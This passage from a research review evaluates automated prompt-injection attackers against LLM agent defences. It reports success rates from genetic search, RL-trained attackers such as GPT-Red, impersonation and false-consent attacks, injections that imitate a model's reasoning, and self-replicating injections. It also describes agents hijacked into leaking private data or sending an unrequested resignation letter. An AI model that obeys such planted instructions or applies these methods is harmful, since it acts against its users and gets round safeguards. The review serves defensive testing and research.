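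Repeated sampling needs only one set of 300 attempts per goal, since the formula for stored attempts gives the expected result at every smaller budget. The formula doesn't work for tree search or linear refinement, because later attempts build on earlier ones and a random ten can't stand in for the first ten. For those methods, the researcher has to record which attempt first achieves each goal and repeat the whole search with different random seeds. If the search plans differently depending on its budget, each budget also needs its own search.

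The experiment would need about 390 goals per method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one, or somewhat fewer if both methods attack the same goals. At 300 runs per goal, that is up to 117,000 target runs for each method and random seed, more than RL-Hammer used for its entire training.

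## Using automated attackers to test and train defences

A developer can use an automated attacker to test a defence, by having the attacker search for inputs that get past it, or to train the agent on the inputs it finds. For both uses, it matters whether the attacks are fixed, meaning they were written before the defence existed, or adaptive, meaning the attacker develops them against the defended system.

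### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using the attacks they thought most likely to break each one. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, others train the model further on examples of attacks, several screen text with a separate classifier, and two rely on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. The attacks came from gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, genetic search and an online competition with more than 500 people.

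Four of the defences protect models that have no tools. On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, a prompting defence, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training defence. It ran 32 sessions of five tries each for every case. The gradient attack, which was tested only on RPO, reached 96%.

The other eight defences protect agents, and genetic search was the automated attacker used against them. It could run the target up to 800 times for each of 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. Two of the defences use prompting. They are Spotlighting, which marks which text is trustworthy, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two, but attacks found by genetic search succeeded against both at least 95% of the time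 on three of the four models tested.

The fourth model, GPT-5 Mini, held up better. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
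| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested that way on that model would have appeared to stop every attack. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, too large a drop to put down to chance with 80 cases. This conflicts with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompting defences add no robustness, although the Gemini results fit it. They expect that running several searches in parallel on each case would raise the attack success rates on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

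A defence can also slow an attacker down without stopping it. The training that turned Llama 3.3 70B into Meta-SecAlign-70B cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search still succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 100% on the original model. The median number of runs before the first success rose from 14 to 37, which might matter to an outsider who risks detection with every attempt. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set such obstacles aside because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break.

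### People against the search

People and the genetic search attacked the same 29 AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with 800 runs per scenario. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded.

Comparing the algorithm's single search with the attempts of hundreds of contestants favours the people, because each contestant amounts to a separate search. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 runs, and its results varied greatly from one run to the next, so restarting it several times would probably have helped more than letting it run longer.

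The search tried many disguises and formats, but at a glance Nasr and colleagues saw no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. This is another limit, and restarts might not fix it. Hundreds of people bring a wider range of ideas than a single language model, and only one of them has to find an attack that works.

Attackers trained at a much larger scale have since outperformed people in at least one test. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in an indirect prompt injection test, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how many attempts either side made, so it is unclear whether GPT-Red's attacks were better or it simply made more of them.

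### Google's training of Gemini

Training a model to resist attacks is a contest between two optimisers. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $g$ for an attack goal and $J_\theta(x,g)$ is 1 when attack $x$ achieves that goal, the developer wants

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\max_{x\in\mathcal{A}} J_\theta(x,g)\Big]$$

In practice, $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the attacks that a search has found, although ideally it would contain every text an attacker could write. If the developer never updates $\mathcal{A}$, the model can learn to reject those attacks and little else. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers searched for new attacks during training, and only against the kind of attack they had searched for.

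Shi and colleagues describe how Google used its attackers to train Gemini 2.5. They generated a wide range of conversations with different tools and private data. They used three attacks, including their version of TAP, to find injections that worked, and a language model to expand these into many thousands more. To get good responses for training, they ran the model with an added warning not to reveal private information and kept the replies that did only what the user had asked. They trained Gemini on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

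Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had not run fresh attack searches against it. They first replayed attacks developed on Gemini 2.0, using 1,799 prompts that involved five tools absent from the training. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. But the fresh TAP searches described earlier succeeded against Gemini 2.5 in 94.6% of conversations through the calendar, which was also absent from the training, and in 53.6% through email, which the training included.

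Gemini's developers report that training the model on examples of attacks reduced attack success by about 47% on average. Their figures show that this is a fall of 47 percentage points, not 47 percent. Success fell by about 85 points for the random-token search, but by an average of only about 29 for the two attacks that write ordinary prose. All three attacks had supplied training examples, so these results don't show how well Gemini would resist a method its developers had never used.

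Adding the warning to the trained model's prompt cut TAP's calendar success from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already held TAP to 10.8% on the untrained Gemini 2.0, so the warning accounts for most of the reduction. It can also get in the way when users want an agent to share private details with somebody they trust. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple single-call test and might fail against longer chains of calls.

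### Retraining the attacker for each defence

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* compares two ways of teaching a model to ignore an injection. Both use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection added. Output training teaches the model to answer the second prompt as it would have answered the first. Activation consistency training works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token. It minimises

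$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(p_{\text{injected}})[\ell,t]-h_0(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta$ gives the activations of the model in training, $h_0$ those of the original model, $\ell$ is the layer and $t$ the position. The sum covers only the last tokens that both prompts share, typically about six formatting tokens just before the model starts to reason. The idea is that if the model is in the same internal state at that point, it should go on to give the same answer.

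The paper tests both methods on five small reasoning models without tools. For every combination of model and defence, it trains a new attacker by reinforcement learning, with a design based on AutoInject and about 19,200 trial attacks. An attack succeeds if it makes the model start its reply with a set word. The fixed results below are averages over single attempts, while the adaptive attacker had eight attempts per example:

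| Target | Fixed, output training | Fixed, activation training | Adaptive, output training | Adaptive, activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0% | 0.2% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% | 39.3% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.1% | 2.0% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

The extra attempts account for little of the increase on the Qwen models. With a 0.7% chance per attempt, eight tries at Qwen3-8B would succeed at most 5.5% of the time, far below 59.3%. Testing with fixed attacks can also make the weaker defence look stronger. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training looks better under fixed attacks but worse under adaptive ones.

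The GPT-OSS-20B row also shows that an adaptive attacker can miss known weaknesses. Against activation training, fixed templates succeeded in 39.3% of single attempts, while the trained attacker succeeded only 37.0% of the time even with eight attempts. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked each of eight defences for Gemini 2.0 with three methods. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the undefended model worked better than those developed against the defended one. They suspect that a defence can deprive the search of useful feedback without removing the weakness. A careful test should therefore replay old attacks as well as search for new ones, and report whichever succeeds more often.

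Activation training did better against jailbreaks. With 40 attempts per request, adaptive attackers jailbroke Qwen3-8B on every harmful request before training and on none afterwards. But each attacker had practised on only 15 requests, for a total of about 1,800 attempts. RL-Hammer used 99,200 attempts in its training, so a stronger attacker might well have found a jailbreak that worked.

### Searching for attacks and defences in turn

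A developer can also alternate between searching for an attack on the current defence and searching for a defence against that attack. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, did this with agents that use simulated versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. One agent holds somebody's private information, and another tries to extract it over several rounds of messages. The search rewrites the instructions of one agent at a time and leaves the underlying models unchanged.

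An attack search develops 30 versions of a set of instructions in parallel for ten steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads records of earlier simulations and proposes new versions. At each step, the program simulates every version once and the most promising one ten more times, for a total of 400 simulations per scenario. When a version beats all earlier ones, the program shares that version's best records with all 30 lines of search.

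Zhang and Yang measured the damage as leak velocity, which is 100% if the agent reveals everything in its first action, lower if it reveals the information later, and 0% if it reveals nothing. They searched on five scenarios, chosen because the agent leaked little in them at first, and then adapted the results to 100 others:

| Attack and defence | Five search scenarios | 100 other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
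| Plain request, basic defence | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| First attack found, basic defence | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| First attack, first defence found | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Second attack, first defence | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| Second attack, second defence | 7.1% | 2.9% |

The first attack used false claims of consent and urgency, so the first defence made the agent check for consent. The second attack impersonated the person whose consent was needed, so the second defence made the agent verify who sent each message. A developer who stopped after the first defence would have measured 2.5% and thought the problem was nearly solved.

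Zhang and Yang then found it hard to produce an effective third attack. That may mean the second defence is strong, or only that their search had exhausted the attacks it could find. They also repeated the second round independently, which produced a defence developed without exposure to the original second attack. It held that attack to 6.6%, about as well as the defence built against it. This is better evidence of strength because the protection extended to an attack from outside its own search, although the same procedure and models had produced both attacks. The instructions carried over less well to some other models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the second defence did no better than the first against the second attack.

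The study also gives some evidence, from agents with tools, about how to structure the search. With 30 parallel search lines in each case, sharing the best records between lines helped the search get past a point where isolated lines had stalled. Sharing at every step worked less well because all 30 lines then studied the same examples and became too similar.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in its Atlas web browser. Before committing to an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, often several times. OpenAI expects this access to help it find weaknesses before outsiders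 do, because they can't see the agent's full reasoning.

OpenAI says the attacks could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, which would go well beyond the single extra tool call in Google's tests. It also says some attacks used strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. But it gives only one example and no success rates. In the example, the user asks only for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email makes the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

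When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, giving priority to attacks that currently work. Engineers also use records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions around the model. If criminals start using a new technique, OpenAI can feed it into the same process. One cycle produced a new version of the agent, which OpenAI sent to all Atlas users. People outside the company cannot tell how much safer the update made those users without success rates from before and after it.

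According to the July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI had used successively stronger attackers to train every production model since GPT-5.3. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" prompt injections, a category the announcement doesn't define, worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wallace and colleagues also report that the model's general abilities did not suffer and that it did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

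At 0.05% per attempt, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have up to a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.05% rate also comes from tests with GPT-Red, the attacker whose injections GPT-5.6 had trained on. The test environments were new and GPT-Red could revise its drafts, but OpenAI hadn't trained a new attacker against the finished model, the step that exposed the weaknesses of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-8B. The human-written attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.1% of single attempts. OpenAI and Gray Swan chose their attacks differently, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that resistance to GPT-Red doesn't fully extend to attacks that people write.

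OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Fortune's (2025) article on the Atlas announcement also reported a warning from the browser company Brave that every AI-powered browser is vulnerable to such attacks.

### From simulated tools to deployed agents

Most of these results come from simulations, which can exaggerate the danger. Google's tests assume that the agent always retrieves the planted text and that nobody limits or monitors the attacker's attempts. They also target the model without the further safeguards in the public version of Gemini. Atlas requires confirmation before some consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email, and OpenAI advises people to use the agent while logged out of their accounts when the task allows it.

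If a hijacked agent tries to send a harmful email in 5% of runs and the user approves one in five of those requests, the harm occurs in 1% of runs. But the approval rate isn't fixed either, because an attacker that adapts to the whole product would look for requests that seem reasonable to the user as well as to the agent. A proper test would therefore include the confirmation step, with real people or a realistic simulation of them. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often the attacks it found got past a confirmation.

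Attacks developed in simulation sometimes work on real systems, as GPT-Red's did on the office vending machine agent. Zhang and Yang tried their impersonation attack on GPT-5.1 in the Atlas browser, with a live Outlook account. It succeeded in three of five trials, even though the interface and the model differed from those in the simulation. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the result shows only that the weakness exists outside the simulator.

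Permissions can protect an agent even when the model is fooled. In a plan-then-execute design such as CaMeL, the agent decides which tools to call before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a call. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. But an agent that must plan in advance can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, and Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such designs on those tasks.

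Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in simulations, GPT-Red found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls and plans to train future models not to reproduce such text. Permissions may matter even more for these injections, and outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write emails and files.
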